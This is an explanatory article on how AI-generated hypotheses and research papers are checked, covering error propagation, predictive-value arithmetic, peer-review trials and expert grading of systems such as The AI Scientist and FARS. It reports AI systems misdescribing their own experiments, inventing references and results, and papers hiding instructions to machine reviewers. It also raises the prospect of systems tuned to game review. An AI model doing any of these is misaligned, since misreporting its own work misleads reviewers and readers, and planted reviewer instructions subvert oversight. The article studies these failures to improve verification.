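# Checking the validity of AI-generated scientific hypotheses and research papers

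## What the systems produce and what a check has to establish

Since 2024, AI systems have proposed hypotheses and written whole papers with little or no human help. They run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can also write code, search databases and process the results. Their output looks like ordinary science. A hypothesis comes with reasons and references, and a manuscript has methods, figures and a bibliography. Reviewers, funders and laboratories have to decide which hypotheses are worth testing and which papers to believe, and they bring habits developed for judging the work of humans.

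### Two kinds of system

A hypothesis generator proposes and ranks ideas for people to test. Examples include Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse. Their developers meant both to work alongside scientists, according to the Spanish broadcaster laSexta's *Los asistentes de IA podrían acelerar el descubrimiento científico, según dos estudios*. A hypothesis concerns something that nobody yet knows, so nobody can check whether it is correct when the system proposes it, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents*. People or other language models rate its novelty and plausibility instead, and scientists test it later in the lab.

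An AI scientist system carries a project from the idea to the written paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist. Many of these systems work in machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer. Their papers are cheap and quick to produce. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), reports that The AI Scientist's papers cost roughly $15 each and that another system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* covers a larger trial, in which 936 AI agents published 936 studies in twelve weeks on broad themes that people had chosen.

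A finished paper gives a checker more to examine than a hypothesis alone, because the experiment behind it left code, logs, raw results and data. But the system has already drawn its conclusions, and the checker has to work backwards from them.

### How an error travels from idea to manuscript

Most AI scientist systems follow a similar sequence. The system generates ideas within a field, then searches the literature to learn what others have done and to discard ideas that earlier work covers. It writes code for an experiment and runs it, often in many variants. It then analyzes the results, makes figures and writes the manuscript. Finally, a language model reviews the paper, which in some systems leads to further rounds of revision.

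Suppose the system's literature search records the best known score on a test as 80 when it is 88. The system then looks for an idea that might beat 80, runs an experiment that scores 84, calculates a gain of four points, and reports that gain in the abstract, results and conclusion. The related work section repeats the figure of 80 because it draws on the same notes, so comparing the parts of the manuscript with one another will not reveal the error.

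Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), who built an AI scientist system at Google Cloud, describe this in *ScientistOne* as a general property of such pipelines. Each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input, and the finished paper can look coherent precisely because every section carries the same error. In the pipeline of Lu and colleagues, for example, the language model writes notes after each experiment and later fills in a blank paper template from those notes and the plots, so a wrong note can reach the paper unless a later step goes back to the raw output.

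Omissions also carry through to later stages. *meta-pipe* (2026) presents a ten-stage system for systematic reviews, which gather and combine all the studies on a question. If its screening step wrongly rejects a study, that study is missing from every later analysis. Faults in the experiment itself can be harder to spot, because the code really did output the score and later stages can use it as if it were sound. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) identifies four such faults in current AI scientist systems: choosing an unsuitable benchmark (a standard test for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, misusing a measure of success, and picking a good one from many runs after seeing the results.

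*ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) describes a system that goes further than a single final review and puts its papers through a simulated exchange between reviewers and authors. Such reviews may still miss errors because they may not be independent of the system that wrote the paper. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that science corrects itself only because the people who check a result differ from those who produced it in equipment, training and incentives, whereas one underlying model may generate the hypothesis, run the analysis and validate the outcome with the same blind spots throughout. The difference is probably one of degree, since members of a single laboratory also share methods and hopes, but a system's approval of its own paper is still a weak reason to trust it.

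### Four meanings of "valid"

A person who calls a paper valid may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

A study's conclusion is true if it describes the world correctly. A careless study can do this by luck, and even a careful study can fail to if its sample happens to be unrepresentative.

A paper is sound if its methods and evidence support its conclusion. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, uses the word "validity" only for this and considers it often the most laborious thing to check. A reviewer can form a first opinion of a paper's novelty from the abstract and knowledge of the field, but to judge soundness they have to trace each claim back through the data, methods and assumptions, including those the author left out.

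An idea or result is novel if it was absent from earlier work. Ding and colleagues distinguish novelty as judged by a panel from novelty that survives grounding and testing, and the first is much easier to achieve. Rigour also doesn't guarantee novelty. Times Higher Education reports that, in a blind comparison from the trial with 936 agents, the agents' papers were rated above recent human preprints on experimental rigour but below them on novelty.

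Finally, integrity is whether the text matches what the system did and what exists. Meng and colleagues set requirements for four types of claim. A citation must refer to a real publication and describe its content accurately. A number must match a recorded output, such as a line in a log. A described method must be implemented in the code, and a conclusion must follow from claims of the other three types.

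Ma adds significance, or whether a result matters to anyone. A paper can be trivial even if it is true, sound, new and faithful to its artifacts.

Integrity can fail alone, as an invented case shows. An AI scientist system writes a paper claiming that a flood forecast improves if the river-gauge readings are smoothed before the forecasting model is trained. The claim is true, and later work on other rivers confirms it. The experiment supports the claim with enough gauges and a fair comparison, and no earlier paper contains the result. But the methods section describes a median filter, which replaces each reading with the middle value among its neighbours, while the code computed a moving average. A reviewer with only the manuscript cannot discover the mismatch, though a programmer with the code might find it in ten minutes. An engineer who builds the forecast from the published description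 will use a filter that the experiment never tested.

Real mismatches between text and code can be worse, because they may also invalidate the evidence. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a paper from AI Scientist-v2, a later version of The AI Scientist, that claimed to use MadGraph and Pythia, two standard programs for simulating particle collisions. The code instead fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself. Human authors also leave gaps between text and code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce social-science results from the published descriptions, and traced the largest share of the discrepancies to the original papers, often because the text specified the method too loosely.

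A report can accurately describe work that was itself wrong. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a system that traces each number in a report to a recorded output. Wrong numbers from a defective tool would pass this check, and the paper acknowledges that tracing establishes a number's source but not its correctness.

People often confuse reproduction with replication. Reproduction means running the same code on the same data to see whether it gives the reported numbers. Replication means repeating the study with new data, new code or a new experiment to see whether the finding holds. A successful reproduction shows that the numbers came from the code, but the code may still have a bug. Replication gives evidence about whether the finding is true. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) draws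 a similar distinction but requires new data for a replication, and it notes that some fields use the two terms the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, did so in its 2016 definitions.

### Fluent prose and the price of a check

Before language models, a well-made manuscript was some evidence of a well-made study, because producing one took expertise, data and months of revision. Ma describes authorship as a costly signal of seriousness for this reason. A language model produces confident, orderly text just as easily whether or not a result supports it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that a thin study now comes with clean figures and properly formatted references, without the rough draft that once revealed its weakness.

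Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, compared the complexity of preprints' writing with whether they were published in a peer-reviewed venue, a rough proxy for quality. They measured complexity by sentence and word length, and used a statistical detector to identify abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of such help, but a lower chance among those flagged as assisted. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The study cannot establish a cause, its preprint data end in June 2024, and it concerns people who used a model for help. Still, there is little reason to expect complex writing to be a better guide to quality when a system has written the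 whole paper.

Because a paper's surface is no longer a guide to its quality, the checker has to examine the substance, which can take more time and resources than making the claim did. Asserting that a compound slows the growth of a tumour cell takes one sentence, but testing it takes cells, reagents, controls and weeks of work. Ma finds a similar imbalance in purely written work. Prose presents an argument's claims, evidence and assumptions in a linear order that loses the structure connecting them, so every reader who wants to verify the paper must rebuild that structure for themselves.

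The imbalance varies by field. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can often verify a candidate solution in mathematics or program search immediately and at almost no cost, while each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Ma doubts that better AI alone will close the gap, because a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, but someone still has to apply a better checker to each paper separately. This prediction comes from a position paper and looks weakest in fields where automatic verification already works.

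### How much a pass is worth

Checks are sometimes wrong, so readers also need to know how much to believe a paper that has passed. This depends on four quantities. The property used as the example here is soundness.

- The base rate, b, is the share of all the papers under consideration that are in fact sound.
- Sensitivity, s, is the share of sound papers that pass the check.
- The false positive rate, f, is the share of unsound papers that pass it.
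- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of passing papers that are in fact sound.

The first three determine the last:

PPV = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The numerator is the number of sound papers that pass, and the denominator is the total number that pass. Suppose 10% of papers are sound, and a check passes 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. For 1,000 papers, the outcome is as follows.

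| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Unsound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 papers that pass the check, 80 are sound, so the positive predictive value is about 31%. The check is right four times out of five on both sound and unsound papers, yet it passes more than two unsound papers for every sound one. This happens because there were so many more unsound papers at the start that the fifth of them wrongly passed outnumber the four-fifths of sound papers correctly passed.

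The reasoning comes from the interpretation of medical tests. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied it to science, with statistical significance as the check and the odds R = b/(1 − b) in place of the base rate. One of his corollaries, which bears directly on machines that generate hypotheses in bulk, is that a positive finding is less likely to be true when a field tests more relationships and selects them less beforehand. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply to him, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that his argument for the claim in the title was partly circular, because his model gave even good studies very little evidential weight. Their objection does not affect the formula, which is just Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, but it is still an open question which values to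 put into it.

The formula also shows why polish is a poor filter. If nearly every paper reads well, whether or not it is sound, s and f are almost equal and the positive predictive value is close to the base rate.

If a second check has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it, applying it only to the 260 papers that passed raises the positive predictive value from 31% to 64%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, another response to Ioannidis, showed that replication strengthens findings in this way. However, two automated reviewers built on one model may let through the same unsound papers. If their verdicts always match, the positive predictive value stays at 31%.

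A check's error rate also depends on how many claims the document contains. Banka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, studied reviewers who have time to check only a few of a document's claims. A reviewer who checks five claims at random will miss a single false one half the time if the document has ten claims, and nine times in ten if it has fifty. Their experiments on two collections of fact-checking claims supported the general pattern that adding sound claims around a false one can make a pass more likely and less informative. A long paper can therefore be more likely to pass than a short one with the same flaw.

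Estimates of b, s and f for AI-written papers have to come from the checks themselves, because nobody can look these values up. The checks are blind peer review, grading by experts with time and inside knowledge, audits against code and data, reproduction and replication, laboratory tests, proof checking, comparison with earlier literature, and automated reviewers.

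## Blind peer review of AI-written papers

In blind peer review, experts judge a manuscript without knowing who wrote it. Journals and conferences use it to decide what to publish, and developers of AI scientist systems have used it to argue that their systems can do publishable research.

Most of these trials have taken place at machine-learning conferences, where several reviewers score each submission and the authors reply. An area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers) then weighs the scores and recommends a decision in a meta-review. The same conferences host workshops, which are smaller meetings on one theme that welcome preliminary work and accept a larger share of submissions.

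### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

With the organizers' consent, Lu and colleagues sent three manuscripts by The AI Scientist to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop that examines where deep learning fails and welcomes negative results. The team gave the system this broad theme. The system produced the ideas, code, experiments and text, and nobody edited the manuscripts.

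However, the human team selected the most promising outputs at each stage. It chose the final three based on whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), an earlier account by Sakana AI, the company behind the system, also lists quality and variety as criteria.

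The three manuscripts were among 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 came from an AI system but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. One manuscript received scores of 6 ("weak accept"), 7 ("accept") and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions. It reported obstacles with a training method meant to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways. The other two scored below the threshold.

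The organizers never formally accepted the successful paper. The team had decided in advance to withdraw all three papers regardless of the outcome, because researchers had not yet agreed on standards for publishing AI-written work. The organizers therefore skipped the meta-review, which Sakana AI acknowledges could in theory have led to a rejection. They told the team that they would very likely have accepted the paper.

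The workshop also had a fairly low bar, accepting 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at ICLR's main conference. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, the information scientist Jodi Schneider says a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into such a venue, and Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, calls its papers "okay but not great."

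The team reviewed the three manuscripts itself and judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. Lu and colleagues list the system's common failures as underdeveloped ideas, code that does not implement the main idea, weak methods, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. One manuscript credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network from 1997, to another author's 2016 work.

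Lu and colleagues argue that the human filtering affected only the cost, because the same three manuscripts would have been produced without it, along with others. They are right about the manuscripts, but the filtering also affected the success rate, because without it reviewers would have received a larger and probably weaker batch. The filtering also included checking whether the code did what the text described, which a reviewer cannot judge from a manuscript. This check is especially important for a negative result, because a bug can make a good method appear to fail.

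Some news coverage has confused the AI's paper with the *Nature* article of March 2026, which people wrote to describe the system. ČT24's *AI poprvé napsala vědeckou studii, která prošla recenzním řízením* (2026), from the Czech public broadcaster, reported that an AI had published a study and that one manuscript had scored high enough for a scholarly journal, although it also mentioned the withdrawal. The manuscript had gone only to the workshop. Sakana AI calls the *Nature* article "a paper describing all of this work", and its list of contributions names the people who led the writing. *Nature*'s reviewers therefore assessed the humans' account of the system, and their approval does not show that the AI's manuscript was sound.

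### Zochi and other acceptances

A paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed a more selective review. In 2025 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) accepted it for the main proceedings of its annual meeting, a leading conference on language technology. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, about one in five. According to Intology, the paper's meta-review score of 4 put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

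People contributed a good deal to Zochi's paper, although Intology announced that the system had passed peer review "independently". They set the research area, made the figures, formatted the citations and fixed minor errors. Before submission, they held several rounds of internal review and verified all the results and code. They also wrote the replies to the reviewers, and an earlier version of the paper had already been reviewed at an ICLR workshop. The acceptance is therefore evidence about Zochi's work after people had checked it, and it doesn't show how often such checks find a problem that would have led to rejection.

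A third system, Carl, comes from the Autoscience Institute. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that three of Carl's four papers, which had varying amounts of human input, were accepted after double-blind review. AI News (2025) identifies the venue as ICLR's Tiny Papers track. Sakana AI, a competitor, discusses another group's submissions to that track, probably Carl's. It points out that the reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track accepted the papers because it aims to be inclusive. People had also written the related-work section and polished the language.

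At least one further claim appeared in 2026. Inc. Russia reports that a system from the AIRI institute, Innopolis University and ITMO University wrote a paper on the internet of things that passed blind review at a top-ranked (A*) international conference. The system did about 90% of the work, and scientists did the rest, which was checking and validation. The report doesn't name the conference, so outsiders can't look up the paper or the acceptance rate.

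Blind trials of fully automated papers have become harder to run at leading venues. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written submissions and that authors must state how they used AI. He admitted that conferences usually lack the tools to detect AI-written contributions reliably.

### A conference for AI authors

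Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, took the opposite approach and required an AI system as first author. Every reviewer could therefore assume that an AI had led the work, so the review was not blind to AI authorship. The conference also had no comparison group of human-written papers.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organizers' account of the conference. The conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three language models reviewed each of the remaining 253 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert who had not seen the models' reviews. The organizers accepted 48. No human expert reviewed the other 174 papers, so the results can't show how many good papers the models rejected.

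The models' scores often differed. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. On the papers that a human expert also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by 2.73 points on average, while the other two models' scores differed by about one point. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable results.

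An automated search matched every reference in only 111 of the 253 submissions (44%). The rest each had at least one reference that the search flagged as possibly invented. A failed search does not prove that a reference is invented, but the figure suggests that the authors left much basic checking undone. The organizers also rejected two papers that contained hidden instructions to the machine reviewers.

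Authors had to declare how much of the work AI had done. Papers with at least 95% AI contribution at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. Bianchi and colleagues infer that better papers tended to have more human involvement. The percentages correspond to roughly seven acceptances from 59 of these papers, or 12%, against about 21% for the others. With so few papers, the gap could easily have arisen by chance, and the levels of AI contribution were self-reported.

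### Two committees for the same paper

For acceptance to count as evidence of quality, a second set of reviewers should usually reach the same decision. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports the larger repeat.

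| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |

In 2021 the committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers. If each had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%, so the decisions were better than chance but far from consistent. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, and when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time. The 2014 figures are similar. The committees agreed even less on the top papers. One picked 29 for the conference's more prominent presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

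Much of the disagreement between reviewers comes from personal judgement. Cortes and Lawrence split each score from 2014 into the quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed the effect of harshness, about half of the remaining variation came from shared quality and about half from individual opinion. Some of this difference in opinion is legitimate, because researchers disagree about what is interesting.

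Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with citations seven years later. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, many of which had since appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence rather than soundness, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. But if the conclusion also holds for workshops, the two low scores at ICLR may be better evidence about The AI Scientist than the one high score.

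### From acceptance to soundness

Two committees could agree perfectly and still make the wrong decisions. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that agree because both choose papers by counting the references.

The 2021 figures can be put into the formula for positive predictive value. Suppose that each submission is either good enough or not, and that the two committees err independently. Quite different combinations of the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f then fit the observed results, in which each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers and both accepted the same 11.2%.

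| Submissions good enough (b) | Good papers accepted (s) | Bad papers accepted (f) | Accepted papers that are good enough (PPV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 15% | 42% |
| 20% | 72% | 10% | 63% |
| 40% | 53% | 3% | 93% |

The experiment is therefore consistent with most accepted papers falling short, and also with nearly all of them being good. "Good enough" here means whatever quality the committees jointly responded to, which includes novelty, importance and clear writing as well as soundness.

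Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed area chairs about the papers on which the committees had disagreed, and 48% of the responses described a borderline paper with no real dispute. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work. Four papers that one committee had accepted were eventually rejected because of a fatal flaw. These cases show that a full committee can miss an error that invalidates a paper, but the count is a minimum because it excludes flaws that both committees missed.

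Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. They also argue that rapid growth has made papers less well matched to their reviewers, many of whom are inexperienced or work on other topics. A reviewer with only a few hours and no stake in the question may be unable to establish whether a finding is correct, new and useful.

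The trial with 936 AI agents shows that a paper can make a better impression than the underlying work deserves. The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that two AI models, acting as blind judges, rated the agents' papers above human ones for rigour, with average scores of 9.02 and 7.00 out of 10. Times Higher Education reports that agents in the trial overlooked errors in experimental code when they evaluated only the text, while a journal run by the agents caught flaws by executing the code and data. Human reviewers might have given lower scores, but they too would have missed such errors if they had read only the text.

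Developers may also build systems to satisfy reviewers. Sakana AI itself warns against a future in which the technology's sole purpose is to pass peer review. A system that learns what reviewers like can raise the false positive rate without making its papers sounder. As systems became better at this, acceptance would become weaker evidence that a paper is sound.

### The submissions nobody reports

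An acceptance also means little unless readers know how many papers the developer submitted. If each of a system's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance in n submissions is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 88% for 20 submissions. After one acceptance, the developer can truthfully announce that a blind panel accepted the system's work without mentioning the rejections.

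Kirgis and colleagues make it a central objection to blind review as a test of AI systems that papers are cheap to generate, so a system can submit many and may get one accepted by chance. Clune estimated that The AI Scientist took about $140 and 15 hours per paper, so 20 papers would cost about $2,800. Resubmitting rejected papers improves the odds further. When two committees reviewed the same papers at NeurIPS in 2021, a paper rejected by one had roughly a one-in-seven chance of being accepted by the other.

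The best-known successes don't appear to have come about this way. Lu and colleagues state that they submitted only to the ICLR workshop, and Intology states that it submitted a single paper to avoid burdening reviewers. But the same arithmetic applies across companies. If 20 developers each submit one paper with a 10% chance of acceptance, there is again an 88% chance that at least one paper is accepted, and the other developers have little reason to publicize a rejection. The public record can therefore overstate the success rate even if every developer is honest about its own submissions.

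HeadTopics' *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革* describes two AI-written papers on modelling light pulses that the journal *IEEE Access* rejected. A person wrote one using general-purpose language models and more than 20 prompts, and the journal's automated checks found invented or unverifiable references. The AI scientist system FARS generated the other within a day. The journal objected that most of its references were preprints, and its figures contained random dots and lines with meaningless labels. Both papers had obvious faults, so their rejection does not show that the journal would have caught a well-hidden error.

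Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* lists both accepted and rejected papers, with their reviews and scores, so anyone can calculate a success rate. A company could do much the same by announcing each submission before the decision arrives.

Even with every submission disclosed, three papers are too few to measure a success rate. For one success in three, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 91%. A system whose papers each had a 10% chance of acceptance would get exactly one of three accepted 24% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.9²). With a 70% chance per paper, the same as the workshop's average submission, this would happen 19% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.3²). The ICLR result therefore barely distinguishes a system that usually fails from one that performs like the workshop's ordinary authors. It does show that the system could produce a passing manuscript.

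### The case for blind review

Lu and colleagues call blind submission perhaps the "fairest test" of their system's work, and they have a good argument. Human papers face the same reviewers, guidelines and scoring scale. An AI-written paper that passes has met a standard its developers did not design, and critics who trust the process for human work need a reason to distrust it here. Noise in the process affects human authors too. Over many submissions with full disclosure, it would largely average out, so comparing acceptance rates would be informative.

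Blinding also protects against prejudice. Sakana AI asks whether reviewers should judge a paper on its merits before learning that an AI wrote it. Despite their criticism, Kirgis and colleagues accept that prejudice is a real problem. The experts in their own study knew they were grading AI-written papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Blinding gave only partial protection at the ICLR workshop because reviewers knew that the pool included AI-written papers and could have become suspicious of any manuscript with an odd citation. This suspicion might have lowered the scores of the AI-written papers, or of human papers that resembled them.

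Applying the same review standard to human-written and AI-written papers does not give the same assurance about both. A reviewer who reads that an experiment used five random seeds normally trusts the statement. That trust rests on experience with human authors, who usually know what they ran and risk their reputations if they misreport it. An AI scientist system can describe an experiment that its code never performed, and it has no reputation to lose. A reviewer who knew that an AI system wrote the paper could ask for the logs and check the references first, but blinding hides the paper's origin.

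## Grading by experts with time and inside knowledge

Some graders have much more information than a conference reviewer. They may have the code and logs behind a paper, months of their own work on the same question, or a report of what happened when another expert tried the idea out. Three research teams have each given graders one of these advantages. In two of the studies, the graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers.

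### All the papers from one run

FARS, an AI scientist system from the company Analemma, produced one of the manuscripts that *IEEE Access* rejected. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the system's first public run, which lasted 417 hours and produced 166 machine learning papers at about $1,120 each. They gave the system nine starting topics, such as memory in AI agents, but 94 of the papers were on topics it found itself.

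The team released every completed paper along with its code, logs and results, which avoided selective reporting of finished papers. But the system still did some filtering by assessing its own proposals before running any experiments and revising those that fell short. If a proposal kept failing, the system went ahead with the best draft it had.

Analemma recruited reviewers through an open call on social media and picked 88 of the 583 applicants for their expertise, standing and experience. Most of the 88 were PhD students, but 72 had already reviewed more than 20 papers. Of the 88, 55 wrote at least one review. They produced 282 valid reviews covering 140 papers, and the other 26 papers got none.

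The review form used ICLR's rating scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where 6 is the acceptance mark. Its instructions were not to mark a paper down for being short and to treat a careful refutation of a hypothesis as a full contribution. Reviewers had to check more than they would for a conference. They compared each manuscript with the paper's code, logs and raw output, and looked for eight kinds of integrity failure, such as invented references, numbers that don't match the logs, and methods that differ from the code.

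The average rating was 3.17. About half the ratings were 0 or 2, 31.2% were 4, and 17.7% were 6. No reviewer gave an 8 or a 10.

Sixteen of the 140 papers (11.4%) averaged 6, but 14 of these had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or more reviews, only two averaged 6. Nobody rated any paper above 6, so every reviewer of those two papers must have given a 6. About 15% of the ratings for the 95 papers were 6s. If reviewers had assigned the same number of 6s at random, about one paper would have received only 6s. Two such papers are therefore weak evidence that the reviewers agreed on a small group of good ones.

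These ratings give a rough first estimate of the base rate for one system's unselected output. Suppose that 5% of its papers are good enough, and that a check passes 80% of the good papers and 20% of the others. Only about 17% of the papers that pass would be good enough, compared with 31% when the base rate was 10%.

Reviewers also scored presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 to 4. Presentation had the highest average, at 2.46, followed by soundness at 2.15 and contribution at 2.00. But presentation correlated least with the overall rating, at 0.45, compared with 0.65 for soundness and 0.74 for contribution.

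Tang and colleagues had a language model sort the reviewers' comments by topic. It found criticism of the experiments in 92.9% of the reviews, including every review that gave a 6. The most common complaints were that FARS had used too few datasets and that its results might not hold in other settings. Analemma had configured FARS to write short papers, which explains some of this, but a number of papers lacked even the few well-chosen experiments that a short paper needs. Reviewers often ask human authors for more experiments too, and the study had no human-written papers for comparison, so we can't conclude from the 92.9% that FARS does worse than people in this respect.

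The integrity check is more informative, because whether a reference exists is a matter of fact. Reviewers recorded an integrity failure in 47 reviews, affecting 39 papers, or 27.9% of those reviewed. Failures were concentrated in the lowest-rated papers, with 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0 recording one, compared with 2.0% of those that gave a 6. Comments in 22 reviews reported methods or baselines (existing methods used for comparison) that did not exist or did not match the code, and comments in 21 reviews reported invented or untraceable results. A reader with only the manuscript would have missed many of these problems.

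Even with the artifacts, reviewers did not always agree. FA0064, one of the best-rated papers, received scores of 6, 6 and 4, and one reviewer raised integrity concerns about its artifacts. Analemma later did its own brief integrity check and posted the paper as a preprint. At least 31 of the 39 flagged papers were flagged by just one reviewer, and 45 of the 140 papers had only one reviewer. More reviewers might have flagged more papers, though some of the flags might have been mistaken.

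The developer ran this study of its own product, and two of the named reviewers also co-wrote the *FARS* paper. Reviewers chose which papers to review, so the 26 that nobody picked may differ from the rest. Papers with a single reviewer got a 6 about twice as often as the others, which may be chance or a result of which reviewers chose which papers. Reviewers reported using a language model in 74.5% of the reviews, mostly to polish the wording or summarize. A developer's interest would normally push scores up, so the low human average of 3.23 per paper is more convincing than any favourable comparison. In one such comparison, an automated reviewer gave FARS an average of 5.00, ahead of six other systems.

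### Shadow evaluations

An expert with the code can tell whether a paper reports its experiments accurately, but may not know whether they were the right experiments. Kirgis and colleagues therefore turned to people who had already worked on the same question. In a shadow evaluation, an AI agent receives the central question of a paper that is finished but not yet public, so it can't find the answer online or recall it from training. The agent investigates the question and writes its own paper, which the original authors grade as they would a conference submission. The idea came from co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post by members of the team.

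The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, known as Personas, examines whether a language model's personality can be broken into separate traits and controlled by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second, known as TabPFN, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old, and the task was to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy has dropped.

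Both agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, using OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model work with tools over long periods. Each had $3,000 of model credit, further credit for graphics processors, and full web access, and could send drafts to several automated reviewers. The human team extended the deadline from five days to six, fixed a software bug, and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did not help with the research itself.

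Both graders clearly rejected the papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none gave a useful alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, knew from his own work that these signals fail, so he accepted the individual results. But he rejected the conclusion, because a few failures can't rule out every other signal from inside the model. He also recognized the alarm that the agent recommended as either an existing method or part of another. And he asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public, since a poor copy would make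 the rival look worse than it is.

The Personas agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting how many of the model's words came from a list typical of it. David Africa, the grader, pointed out that the score could rise because the model had learned the vocabulary, even if its behaviour had hardly changed. He also questioned the five traits, which the agent appeared to have picked by hand. He did find it interesting that a model trained only on the style of harmful answers did not start giving harmful ones.

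Kirgis and colleagues went through the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

- The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and then presented the negative results as findings.
- They did not respond creatively to problems. When automated reviewers criticized the design of a study, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats.
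- They didn't abandon failing approaches. They reran experiments and made small changes, but neither agent started again with a new plan after the first ten hours.
- They misjudged their resources. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five, and both agents finished with more than half their model credit unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

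The agents did well at engineering. They set up and repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. This was better than expected, since 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question beforehand had predicted that an agent would get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. Both graders were also impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

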